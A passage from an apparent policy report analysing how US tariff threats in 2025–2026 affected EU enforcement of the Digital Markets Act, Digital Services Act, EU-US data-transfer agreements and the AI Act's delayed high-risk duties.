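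In the joint statement of August 2025, both sides committed "to address unjustified digital trade barriers", as quoted in GMF's *The EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act*. The statement did not name either law or explain which barriers were unjustified, so the Commission could say that it had promised nothing about its platform laws. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer evidently expected more. In December he was "disappointed" that the EU had not moderated its enforcement after the deal, according to Semafor's *US 'disappointed' with EU over Big Tech treatment* (2025).

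The EU made one definite digital concession in the statement when it confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which European telecoms companies wanted to charge firms like Netflix and Google for the traffic they generate. No such fee existed at EU level, so the EU gave up only a possible future rule. Many European governments had also disliked the idea, which makes the concession smaller than it looks.

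Within days, Trump was again threatening tariffs and chip restrictions over digital rules and taxes. Commission spokeswoman Paula Pinho answered that the EU had a "sovereign right" to regulate economic activity on its own territory, as quoted in Accounting Today's *EU defends digital taxes after Trump calls them unfair on US*.

The clearest attempt to link trade to the EU's technology rules came on November 24, 2025, when Greer and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick met EU trade ministers in Brussels. Lutnick offered a "cool steel and aluminum" deal if the EU rolled back those rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Lutnick meets with EU Leaders in Brussels* put it more mildly, saying he had urged a "balanced approach" to digital regulation. *Greer, Lutnick optimistic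 EU will address digital issues* (Fortnam, 2025) reported that Lutnick also wanted the EU to move first.

Teresa Ribera, the Commission vice-president in charge of competition policy, replied that the digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation". She then accused Washington of blackmail in a POLITICO interview, summarized in razomua.media's *EU commissioner accuses US of blackmail over EU digital rules*. Lutnick was offering to remove a tariff that the EU already faced, though, not threatening a new one. That made the offer easier to refuse, because refusing would leave steelmakers no worse off and nobody in Brussels would be blamed for a new loss.

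But at the same meeting, Germany's economy minister, Katherina Reiche, said Berlin was also critical of European digital legislation and gave the DSA and DMA as examples, according to European Newsroom. So if Germany later weakened its support for the DMA, that alone would not be evidence of American pressure. Four days after the meeting, officials expected the Commission to keep trying to calm American concerns despite what Ribera had said (Thomas, in *EU To Dilute Digital Act Despite Tough Words*).

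In April 2026 Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič told reporters that the EU "cannot give anything that concerns our legislation" but was ready for a digital dialogue, Euronews reported. That month Greer said the two sides were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever", according to ITIF. The Commission had refused to bargain over the law itself but had given the US government a regular occasion to discuss how the Commission applies it.

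The tariff side of the deal went ahead separately. On June 25, 2026, the Council adopted the two regulations that cut the EU's tariffs, according to EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026). The European Parliament had added an expiry date and a suspension clause, but no one gave up any part of the DSA or DMA to get them passed. A month later the EU was seeking lower American tariffs on a further €150 billion of exports, and Kroet and Pandiello (2026), in *Turnberry enters year two as EU-US trade talks move beyond tariffs*, expected Washington to ask for changes to technology rules in return.

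By October, though, Washington's demand seems to have been about enforcement. In a passage from POLITICO that Penfrat (2026) posted, two people said the Commission had passed on an American message to EU governments that the United States would not lower tariffs on steel and a range of other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the DMA. The Commission declined to comment. American negotiators may have concluded that they could not get the law changed, or they may have cared more about the next fine.

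### Fines, threats and visa bans

The Commission issued its first DMA fines on April 23, 2025, two months after Trump's memorandum and during that spring's tariff crisis. It fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. On September 5 it fined Google €2.95 billion under ordinary competition law for favoring its own services in online advertising. Trump called the penalty "discriminatory" and said he was prepared to open a Section 301 case, according to JURIST's *EU fines Google $3.46B for antitrust violations*. Days later Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that "we set our own standards, we set our own regulations", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *EU defends tech rules as Trump threatens retaliation*.

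On December 5, the Commission issued the first DSA fine, €120 million against Elon Musk's X. TechInformed lists three breaches, all concerning transparency. X sold blue checkmarks in a way that could deceive users about who had been verified, its advertising archive fell short of the law's requirements, and it did not give researchers the data they were entitled to. The fine did not settle whether X had met its duty to assess and reduce the risks on its platform, which is the part of the DSA most like an AI safety rule.

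USTR responded with a social media post that named DHL, SAP, Capgemini and other European companies it said had enjoyed free access to the American market, and warned of fees or restrictions on foreign services. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that the list included the French developer Mistral AI. An American penalty for European platform regulation could fall on one of the few European companies that build large AI models. Mistral would then have a reason to lobby for weaker enforcement of a law that does not apply to it.

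On December 23 the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country over what it called censorship of Americans. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA. The others worked for organizations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Visa bans put no pressure on exporters, so they are unlikely to mobilize an industry the way a car tariff would. But they may make officials and researchers think about what they personally risk by working on a rule that the US government dislikes.

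On July 23, 2026, the Commission imposed the largest DMA fine, €890 million (about $1.015 billion), on Google for favoring its own services in search results and for unfair practices in its app store (Inayatullah (2026), in *EU fines Google €890 million over competition rules*). Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, replied that the DMA would force the company to "dismantle safety protections on Google Play" (Superville and Binkley (2026), in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). Greer also spoke of serious risks to users' privacy and security.

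"A real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire," Greer said in his statement, according to USTR. If the Commission accepted this, it would have to stop issuing decisions for as long as the dialogue lasted, and either side could make it last for years. On the day of the fine, a Commission official took the opposite position, saying that the Commission adopts a decision "when our case is ready" (*Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, US Trade Representative says*, 2026).

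### The investigation announced in July 2026

The day after the Google fine, Trump wrote that his post served as notice of an immediate trade investigation into the "robbing" of American companies. He predicted that the penalties "will be entirely reversed" and that a substantial tariff would follow as soon as possible. Google's spokesperson thanked the administration for its engagement.

Trump announced a Section 301 investigation of the EU's digital rules in a post, but USTR has to open such a case formally. When it opened one about German drug prices in the summer of 2026, it asked Germany for consultations, published a notice describing the practices at issue, invited comments by August 10 and scheduled a hearing for September 22. As of early December, USTR does not appear to have taken these steps for the EU's digital rules, so the investigation Trump announced had no official scope,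 timetable or findings.

Trump's remarks suggest a case about fines on companies such as Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon. The members of Congress who had asked for an investigation that week wanted it to cover both the DMA and the DSA, according to The Next Web. AI safety rules do not seem to have been part of either request. USTR could still include them when it drafts a notice, and the AI Act's fines, which also depend on worldwide turnover, would be obvious to add to such a complaint.

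This was at least the third such warning in eleven months. Trump had threatened a Section 301 case after the September 2025 fine, and in December an unnamed source told Bloomberg that the administration was preparing one. Washington may gain by waiting, although empty warnings should lose force with repetition. Until a case opens, American negotiators can offer not to open it, and the statutory deadlines do not start. Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* noted that a new investigation would take months.

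The administration can also seek digital terms in return for settling its excess-capacity case, which led USTR to propose a 15% tariff on EU goods in November 2026. The Commission had said in March that the sources of overcapacity "do not lie in Europe", Euronews reported.

EU trade ministers met in Brussels on November 30, five days after USTR published the proposal. They reviewed relations with the United States, and Greer joined them by video to "further discuss transatlantic trade cooperation", according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026). The Council's summary records no agreement on digital rules. The next day, Euronews' *EU-US trade deal under pressure as steel tariffs hit 50%* (2026) discussed whether the EU would retaliate. The EU had kept the text of its platform laws unchanged through two years of US pressure but had not secured lower steel tariffs.

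### Signs of delayed enforcement

The best-documented delay concerns Google's advertising fine. Google had reportedly learned that the decision would come on September 1, 2025, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. The Commission put the decision on hold hours before the planned announcement, according to MLex's *Google's adtech fine pulled at last minute over EU-US trade tensions*. MLex also reported that Šefčovič, who was in the middle of tariff talks, had opposed the fine, and that the US Department of Justice had written to the Commission asking for a delay. At the time, the EU was waiting for Washington to lower its tariff on European cars, according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2025).

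The Commission denied the story, saying that the investigation was "still ongoing" and that "no decision has been taken", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission denies that Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič has intervened*. This denial is weak because both statements would also be true if Šefčovič had blocked the decision. A day later, he came close to confirming that he had intervened when he said that he supported the investigation and that using internal procedures was "nothing out of the ordinary" (Crofts (2025), in *Šefčovič says 'procedures exist for a reason' after blocking EU's Google fine*).

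The Commission adopted the fine on the Friday, four days late. During the delay, Tomaso Duso, who chairs Germany's Monopolies Commission, an advisory body on competition, warned that competition policy "must not become a pawn of the Trump administration". The criticism may have shortened the delay. Andreas Schwab, the MEP who led the European Parliament's work on the DMA, alleged a much longer delay, saying von der Leyen's office had blocked the fine since May, according to Briefly's *MEPs blast Commission over claims it blocked Google adtech fine*. If he was right, Google gained about four months, and the hold-up began before the Turnberry deal, when the EU had most to fear from the tariff talks.

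The timing of the DMA case against Google is another reason for suspicion. In March 2024 the Commission opened five DMA investigations at once, against Apple, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Under the law, the Commission should try to finish such cases within 12 months. It fined Apple and Meta after 13 months but Google only after 28. These cases make a better comparison than unrelated ones because they share a law, a regulator and nearly the same starting date.

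The search case still does not isolate the effect of tariffs, because Google offered several changes to its search results along the way, and the Commission had to work out whether they would satisfy hotels, airlines and comparison sites that wanted different things. But politics probably played some part. Küsters, writing a month before the fine, reports that the Commission had prepared a substantial penalty and that commissioners had held it back under American diplomatic pressure. Küsters's source is an article by Max von Thun, who campaigns for tougher enforcement, so this claim carries less weight than the reports about the advertising case.

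The size of the fines is harder to interpret. Except for the September 2025 fine, the percentages in the table are approximate and based on the company's revenue in the previous year.

| Date | Company | Law | Fine | Share of worldwide revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2017 | Google (shopping) | Competition law | €2.42 billion | 3.0% |
| July 2018 | Google (Android) | Competition law | €4.34 billion | 4.5% |
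| March 2019 | Google (search advertising) | Competition law | €1.49 billion | 1.3% |
| April 2025 | Apple | DMA | €500 million | 0.15% |
| April 2025 | Meta | DMA | €200 million | 0.14% |
| September 2025 | Google (advertising technology) | Competition law | €2.95 billion | 0.9% |
| December 2025 | X | DSA | €120 million | – |
| July 2026 | Google (search and app store) | DMA | €890 million | 0.25% |

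As a share of revenue, the fines on Google, Apple and Meta since Trump returned to office are all smaller than the three earlier fines on Google. X earns far less than those companies, so its fine was probably a much larger share of its revenue. Much of the decline for Google comes from the growth of its revenue, which more than quadrupled between 2016 and 2025. In competition cases, the Commission also starts from sales in the market concerned, not from total revenue. In euros, Google's September 2025 fine is the second largest in the table, and MLex reports that the Commission raised it by 60% because Google was a repeat offender. That is hard to reconcile with a regulator trying to appease Washington, especially as people had told Reuters the week before to expect a modest fine.

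The DMA fines look more lenient. Alphabet, with $403 billion in revenue, could have been fined about $40 billion, roughly forty times the actual fine. But regulators rarely go near a legal maximum, and the Commission issued no DMA fines before the tariff threats that could serve as a comparison. It fined Google more heavily in 2026, relative to revenue, than it had fined Apple and Meta a year earlier, so the threats made in between did not obviously reduce the fines.

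Küsters tried to measure the change across all DMA enforcement, using a database of official documents kept by researchers in Düsseldorf and Newcastle. Counting from March 2024, when the DMA's duties began to apply, the Commission published about 18% more documents a month after Trump's inauguration than before it. But formal enforcement decisions fell 37%, from 1.34 a month to 0.85.

Those rates imply only about 14 decisions in the ten and a half months before the inauguration and another 14 in the sixteen and a half months after it. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about 15% of the time. The Commission also opened five investigations together in one month of the first period, which inflates the earlier rate. Küsters acknowledges that the natural course of a new law and a shortage of staff could explain the pattern, and concludes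 that the figures are "consistent with, but do not prove" political influence.

The database also contains 12 records of workshops with outside groups before the inauguration and four after it. Küsters thinks the age of the law cannot explain this decline, because workshops let competitors, researchers and civil society comment on cases as they develop. That seems too strong, since the gatekeepers published their first compliance reports in March 2024 and the Commission had good reason to hold a burst of workshops about them. Still, fewer workshops mean fewer outsiders able to notice that a case has stalled.

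### Why the text held and enforcement gave way

Canada's government could stop collecting its digital tax at once and ask parliament to repeal the law later, but nobody in Brussels can do that with the DMA. Only the Commission can propose an amendment, and both the European Parliament and a large majority of member governments must approve it. This normally takes more than a year, so the EU could not have met a one-week tariff deadline by changing the law, even if von der Leyen had wanted to. The process can go faster when the EU's institutions broadly want a change, which is why the AI omnibus passed in well under a year.

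The Commission's own review of the DMA in April 2026 found the law "fit for purpose" and proposed no revision. In the Parliament, members from several parties urged the Commission to enforce the law against Google faster. Küsters examined ten parliamentary questions about the DMA and found that their focus changed during 2025. Until September, members mostly asked whether the law was hurting European businesses or delaying new features. From November, the month of Lutnick's steel offer, they asked whether named companies were complying. Ten questions are too few to show why the focus changed, but there is no sign that American pressure made the Parliament more willing to give up the law.

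Public promises probably helped as well. After von der Leyen and Ribera had said that the rules were not for sale, any amendment that matched an American demand would have looked like a surrender. But those promises cover the text of the law, not how many officials the Commission assigns to a case or when it announces a fine, so commissioners can delay a decision without breaking them.

The EU's size is another possible explanation for why the text of the two laws survived. Canada depends far more on the American market than the EU does, and the EU can retaliate. France and Britain have also kept their digital taxes, so the pattern of taxes falling while platform laws survive has exceptions. A comparison within the EU holds size constant. The Commission considered a digital levy to raise EU revenue but left it out of the budget plan it published in July 2025, eleven days before the Turnberry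 deal. Under the same threats, it kept the DSA and DMA, which were already in force. It may have had other reasons to drop the levy, including the difficulty of getting all 27 governments to agree to it. But the contrast suggests that being in force protects a measure at least as much as being a regulation rather than a tax.

Enforcement lacks most of these protections. The Commission can decide which cases to pursue first, and it does not have to publish a timetable. Companies harmed by a gatekeeper have no formal right to complain under the DMA or to see the documents in a case. Küsters argues that the Commission is not allowed to hold back a decision for reasons unrelated to the law's purpose, such as a tariff negotiation. A court can annul a measure adopted mainly for an improper purpose, but someone would first have to prove the motive, and if a case is merely slow, there may be no measure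 to annul.

So enforcement did change, though less than the critics feared. One fine was delayed by at least four days and perhaps by four months, and the other came more than a year after the fines in the parallel cases. Google still had to pay both. The October 2026 demand shows that American officials did not consider these results enough of a concession to lower steel tariffs in return.

A similar delay could do more damage under the AI Act. If the Commission takes an extra year to stop Google favoring its own hotel listings, rival sites lose money, but they can seek some of it in court. During a year's delay in acting on a developer's inadequate safety tests, the model stays in use, and a later fine cannot undo an accident. The public would also be less likely to hear about the delay. European publishers who had complained about Google's advertising business were watching for the decision,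 and journalists learned within hours that someone had blocked it. A skipped test for dangerous capabilities harms no competitor, so nobody outside the Commission may be waiting for the case to end.

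## Can courts undo a bargain? Safe Harbor, Privacy Shield and their successor

In data protection, an outsider who watches the Commission can challenge it in court. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, has twice persuaded the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, to strike down an agreement that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States. The Commission had negotiated both agreements with the US government, and after each defeat it negotiated a new one. The third agreement is still in force.

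### Why the EU restricts data exports

EU law limits what companies may do with personal data, such as a customer's messages or an employee's medical records. A company could escape those limits by moving the data to a country without them, so since 1995 the EU has generally prohibited such transfers unless the data stays protected.

An adequacy decision lifts the restriction for a whole country. The Commission finds that the country protects personal data well enough, and companies can then send data there without further authorization, according to *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. The Court of Justice requires that people whose data leaves the EU keep a level of protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own, according to *DPC v. Facebook Ireland Limited & Schrems*, a summary by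 Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

Companies can also use standard contractual clauses, a template contract in which the recipient promises to follow European rules. These take more legal work, and a contract between two companies cannot bind an intelligence agency.

Washington had little need to threaten tariffs over data transfers. If data stopped flowing, companies on both sides of the Atlantic would lose business at once, and European companies wanted the agreements too. The three agreements are therefore better evidence about commercial pressure in general than about tariff threats.

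### Safe Harbor, 2000 to 2015

The Commission adopted the first agreement, Safe Harbor, in July 2000, although the European Parliament had asked for improvements. American companies joined by writing to the US Department of Commerce and promising to follow a set of privacy principles. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could act against a company that broke its promise. The department had written the principles "to facilitate trade and commerce", as quoted in the CJEU's *Schrems* (2015). National security requirements overrode the principles, and the Commission accepted that exception.

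In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how much data US intelligence agencies were collecting from American internet companies. Schrems asked Ireland's regulator to stop Facebook's Irish subsidiary from sending his data to the United States. The regulator refused to investigate, because the Commission had already found American protection adequate.

In November 2013 the Commission itself reported that a significant number of the 3,246 certified companies did not fully comply with Safe Harbor, and that the scheme had become a "conduit" through which intelligence agencies obtained Europeans' data. It concluded that Safe Harbor "cannot be maintained" in its current form. But it did not revoke the decision, writing that this would harm the companies that used the scheme. It opened talks with Washington instead, and Safe Harbor stayed in place for almost two more years.

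The Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in October 2015. It held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications violates the essence of the right to privacy, and that people must have some legal remedy. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the immediate fault in the decision approving Safe Harbor was that the Commission never stated that American law in fact "ensures" adequate protection, so the Court did not need to examine the privacy principles. The Court also ruled that the Commission had no power to stop national regulators from investigating complaints like Schrems's.

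### Privacy Shield, 2016 to 2020

The judgment left more than 4,000 American companies without their usual legal basis for importing European data. National regulators gave the two sides until the end of January 2016 to find a solution, after which the regulators might start enforcing the judgment together. The Commission announced a deal, called Privacy Shield, on February 2 and adopted it that July.

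The United States offered more this time, though none of it changed US surveillance law. Intelligence officials gave written assurances about the limits on their surveillance, the State Department appointed an ombudsperson to handle Europeans' complaints, and the two sides agreed to review the arrangement every year.

Schrems had meanwhile revised his complaint against Facebook, and in July 2020 the Court struck down Privacy Shield as well. It found that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no rights they could enforce against the agencies in an American court. The ombudsperson was part of the State Department and could not give the agencies binding orders. The Court upheld standard contractual clauses, according to CJEU's *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (2020). Companies could keep transferring data under those clauses,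 but they now had to check whether American law allowed the recipient to comply with them.

### The Data Privacy Framework, from 2023

For companies whose data American agencies were likely to want, the contracts were a fragile substitute. In February 2022 Meta warned investors that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe. The next month President Biden and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a new data deal in principle. On the same day they announced a plan to ship more American gas to Europe after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The timing led some critics to suspect that one deal was traded for the other, but there is no direct evidence of this.

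In October 2022, Biden signed an executive order that limited surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate. It also led to a Data Protection Review Court, which can issue binding orders to intelligence agencies. The Commission accepted these changes in July 2023 and adopted the Data Privacy Framework, again against the European Parliament's advice.

In May 2023, almost ten years after Schrems's first complaint, Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend its transfers of Facebook data. The new framework gave Meta a legal basis for the transfers before the order's deadline, so they never had to stop.

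noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, a statement by the group Schrems founded, calls the third agreement largely a copy of the first two. That seems too harsh on the question of remedies. Safe Harbor gave Europeans no remedy against surveillance, Privacy Shield gave them an official without binding powers, and the current framework gives them a review body that can order an agency to delete data. The Court's judgments probably helped the Commission get these improvements, because its negotiators could credibly tell Washington that the Court would strike down anything weaker.

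Safe Harbor lasted 15 years and Privacy Shield lasted four, even though both agreements were unlawful. Between July 2000 and early December 2026, one of the three agreements was in force about 86% of the time.

### What has happened to the safeguards since 2025

The current framework depends partly on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American agency that monitors surveillance. In January 2025 the White House asked two of its members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign within two days and fired them when they did not. The Record reported that the chair was also leaving, so the five-seat board had one member and could not open or close projects. LeBlanc told Just Security that Europeans were concerned about the framework, which had relied substantially on the board's independent reporting.

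A federal judge found the removals unlawful that May and ordered the two men reinstated, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended the order. The court then put the case on hold pending the Supreme Court's ruling in a similar dispute about the FTC, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). In November 2026, James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026) was still urging the judges to protect the board.

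The removals had little effect on the first European case about the framework. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, had asked the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to annul the framework, and the court refused in September 2025. It found that only the US attorney general could remove the review court's judges, and only for good reason. It also held that bulk collection of data needs no advance approval if judges can review it afterward, according to the CJEU's *Protection des données* (2025).

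But the General Court assessed American protection as it stood in July 2023, eighteen months before the White House fired the board members. The court said the Commission must monitor later changes in American law and can suspend, amend or repeal its decision if necessary. The institution that negotiated the agreement therefore has the first responsibility for policing it, and the Commission's record from 2013 to 2015 gives reason to doubt that it will do so.

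Latombe appealed on October 31, 2025. His grounds, listed in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025), include the claims that an executive order cannot create a tribunal "established by law" and that the president can secretly add to the permitted purposes of bulk collection. The Court of Justice had not ruled by mid-November 2026.

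A larger change came on June 29, 2026, when the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire FTC commissioners at will. EU treaties require independent oversight of data protection. noyb counted 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's 2023 decision. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, asked the Commission to assess the consequences. Talus (2026) noted in the board's letter, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, that the Commission's decision expressly relied on the commissioners' protection from removal.

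Officials on both sides have defended the framework. Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that a Commission official told a November conference the matter was under "ongoing assessment" and mainly concerned companies' handling of data, not government access to it. An American official added that most complaints are resolved before they reach the FTC. More than 3,700 organizations now take part in the framework. According to Skadden's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), the Commission is unlikely to repeal its decision because it has repeatedly found American protection adequate despite objections from regulators and the Court.

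Lawyers disagree about whether the ruling also undermines the Data Protection Review Court. Propp and Swire argue that it does not in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress*. The Supreme Court removed a limit that Congress had placed on the president, whereas the executive branch restricted the removal of the review court's judges. That restriction may therefore survive legally, but a president can withdraw it at any time. Schrems was drafting a new challenge in August but had not filed it by mid-November.

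### Keeping data protection out of trade agreements

In 2018 the Commission adopted model clauses for future trade agreements, partly to stop trading partners from using a treaty to attack EU data rules. The clauses call data protection a fundamental right and let each side adopt whatever safeguards it considers appropriate, including limits on transfers. They also keep data protection out of the treaty's regular talks on digital regulation. In return, the EU accepts a ban on rules that force companies to store data locally.

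The EU has only partly followed its 2018 clauses in later agreements. Its agreement with New Zealand, in force since 2024, follows them closely. The 2020 agreement with Britain refers to a "right" instead of a fundamental right, and it lets each side restrict transfers only if its law also gives companies generally available ways to make them. A 2024 agreement with Japan on data flows contains a similar condition. EU law meets this condition today because companies can use standard contractual clauses, but a trade panel could still interpret the condition, which the 2018 text was meant to avoid.

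Even the full clauses would not stop a tariff threat. They prevent a partner from challenging data rules under the treaty, and the EU has no such treaty with the United States. They also do not stop the Commission from negotiating adequacy and trade at the same time. The Commission adopted its adequacy decision for Japan nine days before the EU-Japan trade agreement took effect in 2019.

### Do AI safety duties have a right behind them?

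The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the protection of personal data a right and requires an independent authority to oversee it. Governments can change that only by amending the treaties, which requires unanimity. The Charter contains no right to have AI models tested before release. The duty to test them comes from the AI Act, which EU lawmakers can amend by majority.

Some of the Act's duties do protect specific Charter rights. If lawmakers removed the checks on AI used in hiring or policing, campaigners could cite the Charter's ban on discrimination or its protection of privacy. To defend tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, they would have to rely on the right to life. Courts accept that this right can require governments to regulate dangerous activities, but they usually leave the choice of measures to lawmakers.

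A climate case suggests how that argument might develop. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, ruled that Switzerland had violated its citizens' rights by doing too little about climate change. Climate change, like an AI accident, threatens everyone to some degree. But the judges relied on decades of scientific agreement about the harm, whereas experts still disagree widely about how likely a catastrophic AI accident is. The Court also rejected the claims of the individual women who sued and accepted only those of their association.

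### Who could sue?

Schrems could complain because Facebook was sending his own data abroad. When the Irish regulator refused to act, he went to an Irish court, which asked the Court of Justice whether the Commission's decision was valid. A person who suspects a developer has skipped a safety test has no similar route.

| | Personal data | Safety duties for general-purpose AI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
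| Right in the Charter | Explicit | Indirect, mainly the right to life |
| Enforcer | Independent national regulators | The Commission |
| Explicit right to complain to the enforcer | Anyone, about their own data | Companies that build on the model |
| If the enforcer does nothing | The person can go to court | The AI Act provides no court action |

A citizen could try to sue the Commission, but EU courts normally hear such cases only from people whom a measure affects directly and individually. An untested model endangers millions of people in the same way, so none of them is individually affected. The General Court heard Latombe's case despite doubts about his standing, according to Hogan Lovells' *Transatlantic data transfers*, but it doesn't have to do so again. Environmental groups have a special right to demand a review of Commission decisions and then go to court, but AI safety groups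 have no equivalent right.

Consumer organizations may have the best chance in court, because the AI Act lets approved organizations seek orders against companies whose violations could harm consumers, without waiting for the Commission. Nobody has yet shown that this works when a company skips a capability test, and the organization would need evidence held mostly by the developer.

A lawsuit would also be slow. The Court struck down Privacy Shield more than four and a half years after Schrems revised his complaint, while AI developers now replace their leading models within months. By the time a court ruled that the Commission should have acted on an inadequate safety test, the developer would probably have withdrawn the model and released several successors.

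## Did trade pressure delay the EU AI Act?

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, days before they were due to apply. American officials had been attacking European technology rules for more than a year, but European companies and governments had also asked for the delay. The duties for general-purpose AI models, which fall mainly on American companies, took effect on time, so the postponement was not clearly a concession to Washington.

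### What changed and what stayed on schedule

The AI omnibus, the law that postponed the duties, began as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on November 19. The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start a few months after it confirmed that the technical standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the member governments turned these into fixed dates. Parliament approved the final text on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The law entered into force on July 27.

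| Rule | Original date | Date now | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged | None |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged | None |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |
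| National test environments for new AI systems | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 | 12 months |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 | 4 months |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent | None | December 2, 2026 | New rule |

Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch warned Euronews that, under the Commission's digital proposals, someone could be refused a loan because of a biased model and not know it. Some systems will also escape the duties for longer than the table suggests. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the omnibus, explains that a company that sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline may keep selling identical units afterward, and that the duties apply only once it significantly changes the design. Each month of delay therefore lets more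 designs onto the market under the old rules.

The omnibus also narrowed several duties. Machinery no longer falls directly under the AI Act, and the Commission must write similar requirements into EU machinery law by August 2028. AI that only assists users or makes a product more efficient no longer counts as a safety component. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to support such learning. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, states that the EU rolled back nothing already in force, but the staff-training duty had applied since February 2025.

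Other parts of the omnibus made the law stricter. The ban on sexual images followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. The Commission's AI Office also became the sole supervisor of AI built into the largest online platforms and of many AI systems made by the same corporate group as the underlying model. This gives Brussels more power over companies such as Google and Meta, which is hard to explain if the omnibus was a concession to Washington. However, large companies may prefer dealing with one regulator to dealing with regulators in 27 countries.

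The omnibus did not change the safety duties for the most powerful models. According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), these duties cover risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The AI Office could enforce them from August 2, 2026, as planned, even though Trump had threatened a Section 301 investigation of the EU nine days earlier.

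### What American officials asked for

At an AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He criticized two European laws by name, the DSA and the EU's data protection law. Trump issued his memorandum on foreign digital rules ten days later.

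The most direct American intervention on the AI Act came in late April 2025, when the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI. This was a specific request about an AI safety rule, but the mission reportedly made it in a diplomatic letter, not as a condition for lowering tariffs.

Lutnick and Greer brought their steel offer to Brussels in November 2025, five days after the Commission proposed the omnibus. Greer complained there about "the Digital Markets Act and similar regulations", according to De La Feld (2025) in *US administration presses EU for big-tech*. Neither man mentioned the AI Act in his reported remarks, but De La Feld thought the omnibus already "winks at US multinationals".

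Greer was still dissatisfied in December, arguing that the Turnberry deal contained language about "no discrimination against US digital actors", according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). If the Commission proposed the omnibus to satisfy him, it did not succeed. But a negotiator has reason to play down what he has already won, so his disappointment is only modest evidence that there was no bargain.

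The Turnberry joint statement is more informative. In it, the EU promised to address American concerns about its laws on deforestation, supply chains and sustainability reporting. The US still treats those promises as binding. In August 2026 it threatened action, saying the EU had not kept them, according to *US threatens EU over its green reporting rules* (Wälde, 2026). American negotiators could evidently get a particular law into the text when they wanted to, and the text does not mention the AI Act. The law firm Steptoe also considers the Digital Markets Act and the DSA to be the main US concerns.

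In a September 2026 article for ITIF, the think tank that also argued against the Digital Markets Act, Nagrath argued that the AI Act burdens American companies disproportionately and could help China catch up. He urged Europe to simplify its rules and cooperate more closely with Washington. The article appeared two months after the omnibus became law, so it is better evidence of future demands than of what caused the delay.

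### The liability proposal and the code of practice

Political scientists use process tracing to find the cause of a single event. They work out what evidence each possible cause would have left and then look for it. For the AI Act, the useful checks are whether a change came after an American demand, whether it matches the demand, whether it would have happened anyway, and what insiders say caused it.

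The AI Liability Directive would have helped people harmed by AI win compensation. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, in some cases, presumed that the company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission proposed the directive in September 2022. On February 11, 2025, the day Vance spoke in Paris, the Commission adopted a work program that listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It formally withdrew the proposal that October.

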